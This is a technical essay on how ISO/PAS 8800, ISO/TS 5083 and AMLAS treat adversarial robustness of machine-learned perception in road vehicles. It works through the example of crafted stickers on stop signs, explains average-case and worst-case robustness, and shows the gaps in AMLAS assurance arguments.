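# Adversarial robustness in machine-learning assurance frameworks for road vehicles: ISO/PAS 8800, ISO/TS 5083 and AMLAS

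## Crafted inputs, natural variation and how vehicle standards divide the risk

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to behave correctly on the worst input that an attacker can produce within stated limits. It matters for road vehicles because many rely on machine-learned models to read signs and detect pedestrians. A person who alters the scene in front of the camera may cause such a model to make mistakes without touching the car.

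A developer who has to show that a vehicle is acceptably safe can draw on several published frameworks. Two come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI in safety-related vehicle functions. ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), covers vehicles that drive themselves for at least part of a journey. Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), from the University of York, applies to machine-learned components in cars, aircraft or hospitals. The frameworks differ in formal standing and may also differ in what they require a developer to argue about deliberate deception.

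### What a perception model does

A perception model turns sensor data into a description of the road that the rest of the vehicle can act on. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe a typical arrangement for reading traffic signs. Software evens out the light in each camera frame and removes noise. An object detector first draws a box round each object, then labels the contents of each box. The labels and positions go into a database of nearby objects, which a decision component uses to decide when to steer, brake or accelerate.

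Errors at either step can be dangerous. If the detector draws no box round a stop sign, the car may enter a junction at speed. If it draws the box but picks the wrong label, the car may treat a stop sign as a give-way sign, or a 30 mph limit as a 60 mph one.

To build a model that recognises stop signs, developers collect pairs of images and correct labels instead of writing out rules. They assume that some unknown function f produced the labels from the images, and training searches for a function h that approximates f. A loss function measures how far h's outputs are from the correct labels, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce that loss. The hard part is generalisation, which means performing well on images outside the training set. A single high-definition frame holds over six million numbers, and Paterson and colleagues point out that no dataset can contain every input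 a car on an open road might meet.

A crafted input, also called an adversarial example, is a digital or physical input that someone has designed to make a model err, such as a stop sign with a sticker meant to fool the detector. Natural variation is any difference among inputs that nobody designed to cause errors, such as mud on the sign, rain, glare or sensor noise.

A human driver may easily read both a sign splashed with mud and one bearing a sticker designed to deceive a detection model. Mud lands wherever traffic throws it, and most splashes leave the sign readable to the model too. The sticker's designer tries out patterns and positions on the model itself or a similar one, and keeps whatever misleads it most. A small sticker can therefore mislead the model more than a large splash, and researchers have tested such stickers on stop signs. An input counts as crafted here only if someone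 intended it to deceive the model. A football sticker that a teenager puts on a sign out of boredom is natural variation, even if it causes the detector to misread the sign.

Distribution shift is a broader idea, meaning a difference between the inputs that a model receives in use and those on which its developers trained and tested it. Mud on road signs causes a shift if the training photographs showed only clean signs, but not once the developers have added enough photographs of muddy ones. A crafted sticker usually causes a shift too, because the training set is unlikely to contain it. Adding examples to the training set works poorly against crafted stickers, however, because an attacker can design a new one after the developers have finished.

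### Average-case and worst-case robustness

Calling a model "robust" can mean two different things. Here, x is a photograph, y is its correct label, h(x) is the model's answer and D is the distribution of photographs and labels on the road. The loss L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and ε is the highest loss the developer will accept.

The average-case claim concerns natural variation. Let C be a distribution of conditions, and let c(x) be photograph x under condition c, for instance with mud on the sign:

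E[ L(h(c(x)), y) ] ≤ ε, with (x, y) drawn from D and c drawn from C.

In words: the average loss over photographs and conditions, with common conditions counting for more than rare ones, is no higher than ε.

The worst-case claim concerns crafted inputs. Let A be the set of changes open to an attacker, for instance every pattern that fits on a hand-sized sticker:

E[ max L(h(a(x)), y) ] ≤ ε, with the maximum over all a in A and (x, y) drawn from D.

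For each photograph, the loss is the one caused by the change in A that hurts the model most, and the average of these losses over the photographs is no higher than ε. The average still weights photographs by how often they occur but ignores how likely each change is, so a change that would almost never happen by accident counts in full if the attacker can choose it.

A small example separates the claims. Suppose a developer has four photographs of stop signs and 100 possible stickers, and sets ε at 0.02.

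| Photograph | Stickers that fool the model | Average loss | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 100 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 of 100 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 of 100 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 of 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the four | | 0.01 | 0.75 |

If passers-by put up stickers at random, the model errs once in a hundred times, which satisfies the average-case claim. The same model fails the worst-case claim by a wide margin, because it errs on three photographs out of four when an attacker chooses from the same stickers.

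The two claims also need different evidence. Random sampling estimates an average well but is poor at finding a maximum. A tester who tries 30 of the 100 stickers on the first photograph, chosen at random, has a 70% chance of missing the one that works. With real images, the set of changes is far too large to test in full, so attackers search it. A common method holds the model's parameters fixed and adjusts the input step by step to raise the loss, the error measure that training reduces. Developers can run the same search against their own model, but a search that finds nothing proves little, because a better one might succeed. Only a mathematical proof that covers all of A establishes the bound.

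The worst-case claim depends on which changes A includes. If A included covering the sign with a blanket, no camera model could pass. If it contained only invisible changes to single pixels, a model could pass and still misread a sign with stickers on it. A statement that a model is "adversarially robust" therefore has no definite meaning unless it specifies which changes the model is robust against.

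Neither claim generally makes the other redundant. If every condition in C also belongs to A, the worst-case claim implies the average-case one, since an average never exceeds a maximum. But if A contains only hand-sized stickers, it excludes fog, and a model that withstands every such sticker may still fail in fog.

### Faults, insufficiencies and attacks

Different vehicle standards cover different causes of danger, and separate teams often apply them. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems. For example, it covers a failing memory chip that corrupts the camera image.

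ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF) (ISO, 2022), covers hazards that occur even though nothing in the system has broken. These hazards arise when a triggering condition in the surroundings exposes a functional insufficiency, which is a limit of specification or performance. In an example from the standard, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. The inaccurate perception is the insufficiency, and the circumstance that led to it is the triggering condition.

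ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), published jointly by ISO and SAE International, deals with attacks. Developers who follow it carry out a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), which rates attacks by impact and feasibility. The standard clearly covers an intruder who breaks into the vehicle's network and replaces the camera image.

The muddy stop sign clearly falls under SOTIF. The introduction to ISO 21448 lists a lack of robustness to sensor input variations and diverse environmental conditions as a typical cause of hazard, and describes such causes as particularly relevant to machine learning. The sign with the designed sticker is harder to place. A table in the same introduction assigns attacks that exploit "vehicle security vulnerabilities" to ISO/SAE 21434. It assigns effects of the vehicle's surroundings, including weather and passive infrastructure,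 to ISO 21448 together with ISO 26262 and several standards on electrical interference.

A stop sign is passive infrastructure, and the sticker acts on the model just as a triggering condition acts on a functional insufficiency. But the person who designed the sticker is an attacker in any ordinary sense, and ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats from its scope. ISO/SAE define an attack as a set of deliberate actions to realise a threat scenario, which is a potential cause of compromise to properties such as the integrity or availability of something valuable. The sticker is deliberate, but whether it compromises the integrity of anything in the car is debatable, since the camera records the altered sign faithfully and the software runs exactly as its developers built it.

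Both teams can have a good reason to leave the sticker to the other, because the safety engineers see an attack and the security engineers see a performance problem in a perception model. It therefore matters whether a machine-learning framework assigns responsibility for the sticker to anyone.

### What binds a developer and what only advises

ISO/PAS 8800 is a Publicly Available Specification (PAS) and ISO/TS 5083 is a Technical Specification (TS), neither of which is a full International Standard. Under the ISO/IEC drafting rules (ISO/IEC, 2021), a PAS responds to an urgent market need and represents a consensus either of an outside organisation or of the experts in one working group. A TS covers a subject that may later have an International Standard but cannot yet, for instance because the technology is still developing or support is lacking. Neither kind may conflict with an existing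 International Standard, so the committees behind ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083 had to respect the boundaries already set by ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434. After six years at most, ISO converts a PAS into an International Standard or withdraws it.

AMLAS is voluntary guidance, and no standards body issued it. Developers adopt it because the method helps them build a persuasive argument or because a customer expects it. According to ISO/IEC, ISO's documents are not binding by themselves either. They become binding when a law or a contract refers to them.

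The ISO texts follow strict wording rules that separate duties from advice. "Shall" marks a requirement, which a developer must meet to claim conformity. "Should" marks a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. Requirements must also be objectively verifiable, and ISO/IEC forbid phrases such as "sufficiently strong" because they are subjective. A committee following this rule could hardly require only that a model "shall be sufficiently robust". It would have to supply a criterion or require something that an assessor can check, such as a documented argument.

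Whether a sentence in a standard is binding depends on its location as much as its verb. Normative text states what conformity requires, while informative text explains or gives examples. An informative annex may contain requirements, for example for an optional test method, but a developer can ignore them and still claim conformity. Notes and examples in the main text are not allowed to contain requirements. All eight annexes of ISO/PAS 8800 are informative, including an example of an assurance argument and a discussion of safety-related properties. All eight annexes of ISO/TS 5083 are also informative, including the one on artificial intelligence. A paragraph on adversarial examples in any of these annexes would therefore not be binding.

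AMLAS and UN Regulation 155, the United Nations rule on vehicle cybersecurity, are free to read in full, but ISO licenses the ISO and ISO/SAE standards to individual buyers and charges 227 Swiss francs for the 172 pages of ISO/PAS 8800. Anyone can read the catalogue abstracts and previews. The previews of ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083 contain only the contents list and introductory pages, while those of ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434 extend into the scope and definitions. Only licence holders can read most of the clauses containing "shall", so outsiders rely on accounts by scholars and engineers who have a licence. Some of the wording may also change soon. A revision of ISO/TS 5083 has been on ISO's work programme since December 2025, and ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026.

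### Assurance arguments and their notation

An assurance argument is a structured set of claims, reasoning and evidence that a system or component is acceptably safe. A safety argument and its supporting evidence make up a safety case. Paterson and colleagues note that standards and regulations for nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control already require safety cases. The cybersecurity counterpart is the cybersecurity case, which ISO/SAE define as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that risks are not unreasonable.

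Assurance arguments suit machine learning because fixed rules are hard to write for it. In the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, ISO says that AI applications vary too much, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements on process or product. The document focuses instead on principles for building each project's own assurance argument. A requirement to deal with crafted inputs would therefore be more likely to specify what the argument must contain than to set a numerical limit.

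Many engineers draw their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standardised set of boxes and arrows. A claim appears as a goal. A strategy explains how smaller claims add up to a larger one, and a justification can defend the choice of strategy. Context and assumptions state when the argument holds. At the bottom stand the solutions, which is the notation's name for items of evidence. A very small argument about a stop-sign detector might run as follows:

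- Claim: the detector recognises stop signs early enough for the car to halt. Context: city streets, at up to 50 km/h.
- Strategy: argue over each kind of weather and dirt in turn. Assumption: nobody has altered a sign in order to deceive the detector.
- Evidence: error rates on test photographs for each kind of weather and dirt, all below the agreed limit.

Every claim in this argument could be true and the argument would still not cover crafted inputs, because the assumption excludes them. An argument holds only where its context and assumptions hold. The notation helps by putting the assumption in its own box, where a reviewer can object to it. The developer would then have to defend the assumption or add a second branch, with a claim about the worst sticker up to a stated size and evidence from attack searches or a proof.

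Developers rarely start such a diagram from scratch. AMLAS supplies safety argument patterns, which are GSN templates with blanks in curly brackets that developers fill in for their own system. If a pattern includes a claim about robustness, everyone who adopts it has to support that claim or explain why they left it out.

### Three ways to treat a crafted input

A framework's wording shows whether it requires a robustness argument about crafted inputs, leaves those inputs to a cybersecurity process, or treats them as natural variation.

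To require a robustness argument, a text must refer to inputs designed to cause errors, whether as adversarial examples, attacks on the model or worst-case perturbations, and oblige the developer to make and support a claim about them. This invented sentence would qualify: "The assurance argument shall include evidence that the error rate under adversarial changes of a stated size remains below a stated limit." It would be only a recommendation if "shall" were replaced with "should", or an illustration if it were moved to an informative annex. AMLAS does not follow ISO's drafting rules, so the nearest equivalent is an activity that the method prescribes for every user, or a claim in a pattern that every user has to support.

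Deferral appears in scope statements and cross-references. "This document does not apply to cybersecurity threats" and an instruction to handle adversarial attacks under ISO/SAE 21434 would both be examples. Deferral can be sensible, since security engineers know more about attackers than safety engineers do, but it works only if the security process covers the deferred risk. If a TARA covers break-ins to the vehicle's electronics but not stickers on street furniture, no one is responsible for the crafted input.

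Treatment as natural variation is the easiest of the three to mistake for a real requirement, because the text may contain the word "robustness" and a "shall". A clause might require the developer to show that the model copes with noise, dirt and partly hidden signs, but not mention an adversary. Another might list adversarial examples as a disturbance, alongside fog and lens flare, but accept an average error rate over the whole list. The two formulas provide a test. If evidence for the average-case claim would satisfy the clause, the clause covers crafted inputs only as natural variation, whatever term it uses for them.

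A document can combine these treatments, for instance by deferring attacks in its scope and discussing adversarial examples in an annex. A developer then has to follow only the normative text, because the annex just shows what the committee had in mind.

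## AMLAS: what the guidance says about robustness and adversarial behaviour

AMLAS is a procedure for building the safety case of an ML component, meaning a trained model and the hardware and software it runs on. Richard Hawkins, one of the researchers behind it, said in the University of York's *AAIP launches new guidance to assure the safety of machine learned components* (2021) that the team had found no clear and detailed assurance process to accompany the development of such components. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out 17 activities in six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Each stage produces artefacts, such as data sets, test results and logs, which the developer uses to fill in an argument pattern at the end of the stage. Developers may go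 through the stages several times.

In the AMLAS guidance, "shall" marks a required element, while notes and examples only clarify. Much of what Hawkins and colleagues write about robustness is in notes, so it creates no obligation. Their descriptions of the argument patterns mostly use "must", which they do not define.

### Stage 1: requirements inherited from the vehicle

Stage 1 begins with safety requirements for the whole vehicle. A system safety team has already identified the hazards and worked out how wrong outputs from the ML component could contribute to them. The developer then determines which of these requirements the component must meet. The argument's top claim, G1.1, is that the component satisfies them in its defined environment. The accompanying assumption, A1.1, is that the system safety process has identified the requirements correctly. Hawkins and colleagues leave the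 evidence for A1.1 to the overall system's safety case.

If the system team misses a threat, the ML component may therefore have no requirement that covers it. Suppose the team lists dirt, fog and worn paint as reasons the detector might miss a stop sign, but does not consider that someone might alter one on purpose. The developer then receives requirements about dirt, fog and paint only, and can support G1.1 in full without anyone having considered a sticker designed to fool the detector.

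Two duties in later stages could correct such an omission. Stage 2 requires a detailed safety analysis of the model's outputs, and the developer has to report the results to the system team. The analysis would show that reading a stop sign as a speed limit sign is dangerous, but because it starts from outputs, it might not show that an attacker can cause the error at will.

Developers' other duty is to state the assumptions they make about the environment and, in Stage 6, to monitor the key ones during operation and limit the risk if one fails. A developer who assumes in writing that nobody has altered a sign to deceive the detector may therefore have to check on the road whether that is true. If the developer never thinks of such tampering, there is no stated assumption to monitor.

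York also publishes system-level guidance, which can help support A1.1. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) include a stage for identifying hazardous scenarios and leave machine-learned components to AMLAS. They assume that the developer already has a system safety process and describe only what autonomy adds to it. The July 2026 revision mainly changed the verification stage.

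### Stage 2: robustness as similarity to the training data

In Stage 2, the developer translates the inherited requirements into terms that suit a model, such as error rates and bounding-box accuracy. The resulting set "shall always include requirements for performance and robustness of the ML model", so every user of AMLAS has to make some claim about robustness. This claim is G2.5 in the argument pattern.

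In Note 8, Hawkins and colleagues define robustness as the ability to perform well on inputs "different but similar to those present in the training data". Their examples are flooded roads and sensor failure. A stop sign with a small sticker designed to fool the model also fits the definition, since it differs from the training photographs but closely resembles them. But the definition includes neither an attacker nor a worst case. A developer could require the model to recognise 95% of signs with up to a tenth of their surface covered and test this with randomly placed patches, which would support only a claim about average-case performance.

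Note 11 suggests that developers list the dimensions along which inputs vary, including variation related to the technology's known failure modes. Sensitivity to small, deliberately crafted input changes is a well-known weakness of neural networks, so a developer could include such changes in the list. The sample robustness requirements directly after the note cover only lighting and pedestrian pose.

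Under Note 7, a security requirement should become an ML safety requirement only if it influences the safety criticality of the model's output. A requirement to withstand stickers on stop signs would qualify, because missing a stop sign is dangerous, but a requirement to keep drivers' data confidential usually would not. The note restricts which security requirements developers may include but does not oblige them to write any. If they do write one, it can go in the branch of the argument pattern that Hawkins and colleagues leave open for requirements other than performance and robustness.

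### Stages 3 and 4: data and training

The robustness requirements determine which data the developer collects in Stage 3. In one example, a model sorts road signs into 43 classes, and the developer wants images for 7 times of day, 7 kinds of weather and 8 levels of occlusion (how much of the sign is hidden). This gives 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. A sticker and a leaf that each hide a tenth of a sign count as the same level of occlusion, so the developer could collect images for all 16,856 combinations without including any images crafted to fool the model.

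Hawkins and colleagues want the people who gather the verification data to try to break the model by finding realistic ways in which it may fail. This team hides the data from the developers, who might otherwise train the model to handle the failing images without fixing the general weakness. The same reasoning applies to stickers, but the guidance does not require the verification team to search for the most damaging design.

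In Stage 4 the developer trains candidate models and chooses among them. The developer must explain in a log how each key decision affected performance or robustness. Choosing to train on crafted inputs, a common defence, would be one such decision.

### Stage 5: testing and proof

Stage 5 requires at least one verification activity for every ML safety requirement. The developer can use tests, formal verification or both, and has to justify the choice.

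Tests run the finished model on the verification data to check that it still performs well in adverse conditions and under small disturbances. Hawkins and colleagues give an example in which a neural network predicts a car's stopping distance from temperature, humidity and precipitation. When tested at evenly spaced values, the network is safe at all but three points, so the developer needs more data around those points. These tests would miss a failure between the tested values.

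Formal verification proves that a property holds for a whole region of inputs. For image classifiers the usual property is local robustness. Let xᵢ be the value of the i-th pixel of photograph x. The model h is locally robust at x within radius ε if

h(x′) = h(x) for every x′ such that |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i.

A successful proof shows that the model's answer stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than ε. Here ε is the size of a change, whereas in the introduction's formulas it stood for an acceptable loss. The evidence consists of the photographs for which the proof succeeded and the size of the region around each. If the model's original answer was correct, the proof gives the worst-case guarantee for that photograph, with A as the set of all changes of up to ε per pixel.

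Hawkins and colleagues doubt that proofs of robustness around a single sample are worth much for images. In Note 35 they describe a network that is robust around one sample as long as pixel values change by less than 0.06, and comment that the user learns little from this about robustness to rain. In Example 36 they add that ε is meaningful only once the developer has translated it into the terms of the application, such as steering angles.

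They are more positive about proofs for aircraft control, where the inputs are physical quantities. One tool, DeepSafe, divides the possible inputs into regions and checks that no point in a region can lead to a particular wrong answer. For an unmanned aircraft, it found regions in which the system would always advise a weak left turn. Hawkins and colleagues note that misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 is worse than misreading it as 30, so it would be useful to have a similar proof that no sticker of a given size can make a system read 40 as 70.

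### Whether the doubt extends to crafted inputs

Hawkins and colleagues illustrate their doubt with rain, which is a natural disturbance. Whether the same doubt applies to crafted inputs depends on how the attacker changes the image. In the following invented example, a stop sign fills 100 by 100 pixels of a greyscale photograph, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a developer has proved local robustness at ε = 0.06.

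| Change to the image | Pixels altered | Largest change to any pixel | Does the proof cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed noise, added digitally | 10,000 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Designed sticker, 20 by 20 pixels | 400 | 0.80 | No |
| Heavy rain | 10,000 | 0.30 | No |

The proof gives a developer what they need against noise designed by an attacker. The attacker also works in pixel values, so it does not matter that ε cannot be translated into weather conditions. But an attacker who can add noise to the digital image has probably already broken into the vehicle's electronics. They could replace the whole frame, and they have little reason to keep the changes within 0.05 unless a monitor checks for larger ones.

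The doubt does apply to the sticker. It alters only 4% of the pixels but changes some of them by more than 13 times the proven limit, so the proof does not cover it.

Stickers, however, are easier to describe mathematically than rain. A developer could try to prove that the answer stays the same whatever values the pixels take inside any 20 × 20 pixel square. The limit would then be the size of a sticker, which meets the demand for a meaningful ε. The main obstacle is the amount of computation, because such a square fits on the sign in 81 × 81 = 6,561 positions and the proof has to cover each of them for every photograph. Paterson and colleagues report that even proofs for small perturbations do not yet scale to the size of many industrial networks.

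The objection that a proof concerns only one sample is less serious. If a developer draws 1,000 photographs at random and can prove that the correct answer is robust for 900 of them, the worst-case error rate on such photographs is probably not much above 10%.

York researchers have since addressed their own doubt with a method that suits weather better than attacks. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) repeat that robustness to small perturbations "lacks semantic meaning" and describe an alternative. Experts choose a realistic disturbance and express its strength as a number from 0 to 1, and verifiers increase it until the model fails. The researchers tested the effects of haze, contrast and blur in this way on a set of classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. The model that performed best in light haze was not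 the best in heavy haze, which is useful to know when choosing a detector for a foggy region.

But this method covers far fewer possibilities than a pixel-level proof. For a given photograph, each strength of haze produces only one image, whereas an attacker can combine changes to individual pixels in any way. A model could withstand haze at every strength and still misread a sign with a sticker on it.

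### Stage 6: the duty to consider adversarial behaviours

In Stage 6 the developer installs the verified model on its hardware and connects it to the rest of the vehicle. Hawkins and colleagues mention adversaries only in this stage. They write that "integration shall consider erroneous inputs to the model" and name three possible sources: noise and uncertainties in other components, the complexity of the operating environment, and "adversarial behaviours". The developer has to document these inputs in an erroneous behaviour log.

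The same log also contains predictions of the model's wrong outputs. The developer has to base these predictions on test and verification results, and design the system to stay acceptably safe when those outputs occur.

Suppose a developer makes this entry: someone may attach a designed sticker to a stop sign, and the detector may then miss the sign or mislabel it. Three claims in the argument pattern now apply to the sticker:

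- G6.6: the predicted erroneous behaviour will not lead the system to violate a safety requirement. The developer also has to justify that the log is complete enough.
- G6.8: during operation, monitoring will identify any logged behaviour that could lead to such a violation.
- G6.9: when monitoring reveals erroneous behaviour, the system responds acceptably, for example by using a redundant component or by continuing in a restricted but safe mode.

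The developer might support these claims with a map. If the map shows a stop sign at a junction and the detector reports none, the car slows and prepares to stop. This could work even if the sticker fools the detector every time, so a safeguard in the wider system may protect people better than a modest improvement in the model. The map check would fail at a temporary stop sign that is not on the map.

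Monitoring is harder without a map. Habli and colleagues point out that a system can rarely tell during operation whether an image classifier is right, because it has no correct answer to compare against. The 2021 guidance suggests checking statistically that inputs resemble the training data, or using the model's confidence. An attacker may design a sticker to fool these checks too. Voting over successive camera frames does not help if the sticker works in most of them.

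The guidance requires prediction, monitoring and an acceptable response, but it does not require a worst-case test or an attacker model, which would specify what an attacker knows and can change. Without an attacker model, the set A in the worst-case claim is undefined. The predictions in the log draw on testing and verification, but neither has to include crafted inputs. The guidance also does not set a metric, such as the share of attacks that may succeed. A developer could complete Stage 6 with one log entry about altered signs and a convincing account of the map, without testing the detector on a crafted input.

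### Two readings of the duty

AMLAS can be read as requiring an argument about adversaries. It says that developers "shall" consider and document erroneous inputs, and it names adversarial behaviours as one source of them. It also requires developers to follow the Stage 6 process at the first deployment and at every later update. G6.6 is part of the pattern that every user fills in, and the developer has to justify that the log sufficiently identifies erroneous behaviours. It is hard to see how a log could be sufficient if it ignored one of the three sources that the guidance lists. Note 7 supports this reading, since a sticker that hides a stop sign clearly affects safety.

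AMLAS can also be read as only permitting such an argument. The guidance says that erroneous inputs "may arise" from the three sources, but doesn't require the developer to address each one. G6.6 directs attention to erroneous inputs "from the rest of the system", and a sticker comes from the street, although it reaches the model through the camera. Note 8 defines robustness without mentioning an attacker, Note 7 only limits which security requirements may be included, and neither note is binding. In Stage 5 the developer can choose tests alone, without proving a worst-case bound. A1.1 also lets the developer assume that the system team has already found every relevant requirement.

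The wording supports the first reading only in part, because it requires developers to consider adversaries but not to demonstrate adversarial robustness. A developer who never thinks about adversaries has not met the "shall consider" requirement. One who considers them, records that the vehicle's cybersecurity team handles altered signs and gives a reason has probably met it, even if nobody has measured how the model behaves under attack. Average-case evidence is enough to satisfy the requirements of Stages 2 to 5, so those requirements cover crafted inputs only as natural variation.

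AMLAS does not itself refer adversarial robustness to a cybersecurity process. Hawkins and colleagues tell developers to combine AMLAS with other standards, but none of their five examples, which include the 2019 edition of ISO 21448, is a cybersecurity standard.

### Later work from York

AMLAS has changed little as a published document. The University of York's *AMLAS Tool V1 User guide* (2022) refers to version 1.1 of the framework, which, judging by its number, was probably a minor revision. York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy now offers the method on a web page, *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, which mentions no new edition.

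The 2025 journal article by Paterson and colleagues differs more from the original and contains less about adversaries. They rewrote Stage 6 around a deployment assumptions log, where the developer records assumptions about hardware, sensors, software libraries and the inputs the model will receive. They removed the erroneous behaviour log and the phrase "adversarial behaviours". G6.6 is now a claim that the component passes its integration tests, and the pattern no longer has a G6.8 or G6.9.

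The nearest replacement is G6.4, the claim that the developer will manage any violation of the deployment assumptions acceptably. A developer who records the assumption that nobody tampers with signs would have to deal with tampering under G6.4, but nothing in the new text prompts anyone to record it. Paterson and colleagues recommend gathering verification data with "an adversarial mindset", by which they mean looking for difficult but realistic cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

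The 2025 AMLAS article does not explain why it dropped the 2021 guidance's duty to consider adversarial behaviour. It describes redundancy and recovery as obligations of the wider system, and advises combining AMLAS with guidance such as SACE or ISO 21448. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, so stickers designed to mislead a model may fall outside its scope. A safety case can therefore leave out adversarial behaviour if it follows the 2025 article, but not if it follows the 2021 guidance.

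The BIG Argument (balanced, integrated and grounded) places AMLAS in a larger structure. An ethical argument is at the top, supported by a safety argument for the whole system, with arguments for individual models below that. Habli and colleagues use AMLAS as the basis for the argument about models with a specific purpose, such as detecting pedestrians. They also list 18 methods for assuring data. One uses adversarial examples, and another uses trusted data sources and protects the data in transit. Both methods are optional, and neither leads to a claim about attackers.

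Habli and colleagues conclude by calling for closer integration of safety and security assurance. Their reason is the cyber capabilities of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models, rather than altered road signs. Their argument for general-purpose models does cover attackers, because they expect it to include evidence from red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They do not ask for the same evidence about a specialised model such as a stop-sign detector. The two kinds of argument can optionally be linked when a specialised model builds on a general-purpose one, so a detector derived from a large vision model could inherit some red-teaming evidence, while one trained from scratch would not.

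## AMLAS applied: a stop-sign detector and a pedestrian emergency brake

Two published examples apply AMLAS to road vehicles. Paterson and colleagues use a stop-sign detector as the running example in their 2025 article. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a full safety case for a pedestrian emergency brake that runs in a simulator. Neither argument includes a test on crafted inputs, so both show how much a developer can claim under AMLAS without such a test.

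### Requirements for a stop-sign detector

Paterson and colleagues begin with the number of stop signs that a car may miss per 1,000 miles, which a developer could set by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. The detector sees each sign many times, because the camera delivers a series of frames as the car approaches. From the frame rate, the car's speed and its braking distance on a bad road, the developer works out how often and how early the detector has to be right. This leads to three safety requirements:

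- SR1: the detector finds any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- SR2: the probability of reporting a stop sign where none exists is below 1% in each frame.
- SR3: the reported position is within 1.2 metres of the true one.

SR2 is a safety requirement because another driver may run into the back of a car that stops for no reason. SR1 does not specify whether the 95% applies to each sign or to all frames together. If it applies to all frames together, a detector could miss one sign in twenty completely and still pass.

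In Stage 2 the developer turns these requirements into a score that suits a model. MLR1 requires a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. Mean average precision runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the detector misses signs, reports signs that do not exist or draws its boxes in the wrong place. Box placement is judged by intersection over union, the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Because this is a ratio of areas in the image, the developer must also show that a good score keeps the error on the road within 1.2 metres.

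MLR2 is the robustness requirement. It demands the same score across six features of the operating environment:

| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | none, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark |
| Obscuration of the sign | none, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | none, minor, severe |

These values give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Under data requirement DR5, the dataset must include images of every combination that can occur.

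Paterson and colleagues follow the example through the later stages only as an illustration, and give no measured error rates for a detector. The images come from Germany, so the developer removes signs that do not exist on British roads. Too few images show heavy rain, so the developer adds synthetic ones. For verification, the team collects extra images at the extremes of each range and of combinations that trouble human drivers.

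The team also increases simulated fog until the score drops below 0.90, which happens at a fog level of 0.5 in the article's illustrative plot. If the car will meet only lighter fog, the developer may argue that the detector is robust enough. Finally, the team repeats the verification on the car's computer, because it needs a lighter software library that stores the model's parameters less precisely.

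### A crafted sticker that fits the table

Suppose that someone designs a sticker to hide stop signs from this detector, and that it covers a tenth of the sign. The altered sign has 10% obscuration, or perhaps minor damage, so it falls within the ranges of MLR2. The detector scores well on the developer's images at that level, which show leaves and dirt, but it misses the altered sign in every frame. The main claims in the argument would fare as follows:

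| Claim | Evidence in the example | Effect of the sticker |
|---|---|---|
| G2.5: the model meets its robustness requirements | Scores across the six features | Still reads as satisfied |
| G3.5: the data are complete | Images of each viable combination, including 10% obscuration | Still reads as satisfied |
| G5.4: formal verification proves the stated properties | Proof for fog up to a given level | Still true, but concerns only fog |
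| G5.5: test results show that the requirement is met | Scores on the verification images | Still reads as satisfied |
| G6.6: the component passes its integration tests | The same tests on the car's hardware | Still reads as satisfied |

The top claim, that the detector meets its safety requirements in the defined environment, would also appear satisfied, even though the detector fails SR1 at this sign.

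Even a strict reading of MLR2 does not prevent this. Let mAPₖ be the mean average precision on images of combination k. The strict reading is

mAPₖ ≥ 0.90 for every k from 1 to 1,728.

The developer then has to pass in the worst combination, but each combination's score is still an average over images. If the sign fills 100 by 100 pixels, a sticker covering a tenth of it has 1,000 pixels, which allows 2¹⁰⁰⁰ designs (about 10³⁰¹) in black and white alone. The developer tests a handful of coverings at this level of obscuration, and nobody searches for the most damaging one.

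Even with crafted stickers added to the test images, a detector that missed every altered sign could pass if the developer still averaged over all frames. Suppose 200 of 10,000 test frames show signs with crafted stickers, and the detector finds the sign in 97.5% of the ordinary frames and in none of the altered ones. It finds 9,555 of the 10,000 signs, which satisfies a limit of 95% over all frames. The developer would need a separate limit for altered signs, with evidence from a search for the worst sticker.

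A reviewer who thinks of attackers could still object on two points, although nothing in the example prompts one to do so. Under claim G5.9, the developer must show that the test data are sufficient to verify the intent of each requirement. Paterson and colleagues also want a justification for the choice of features.

### Voting over five frames

The rest of the car may compensate for a detector's mistakes. In their 2021 guidance, Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector with a required accuracy of 80%. The system uses the majority result from a series of consecutive frames, so an error in a single frame does no harm.

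The benefit is easy to calculate for a stop sign and five frames. Let p be the probability that the detector is right in any one frame, and assume that errors in different frames are independent. The majority is right if at least three frames are right:

P(majority right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

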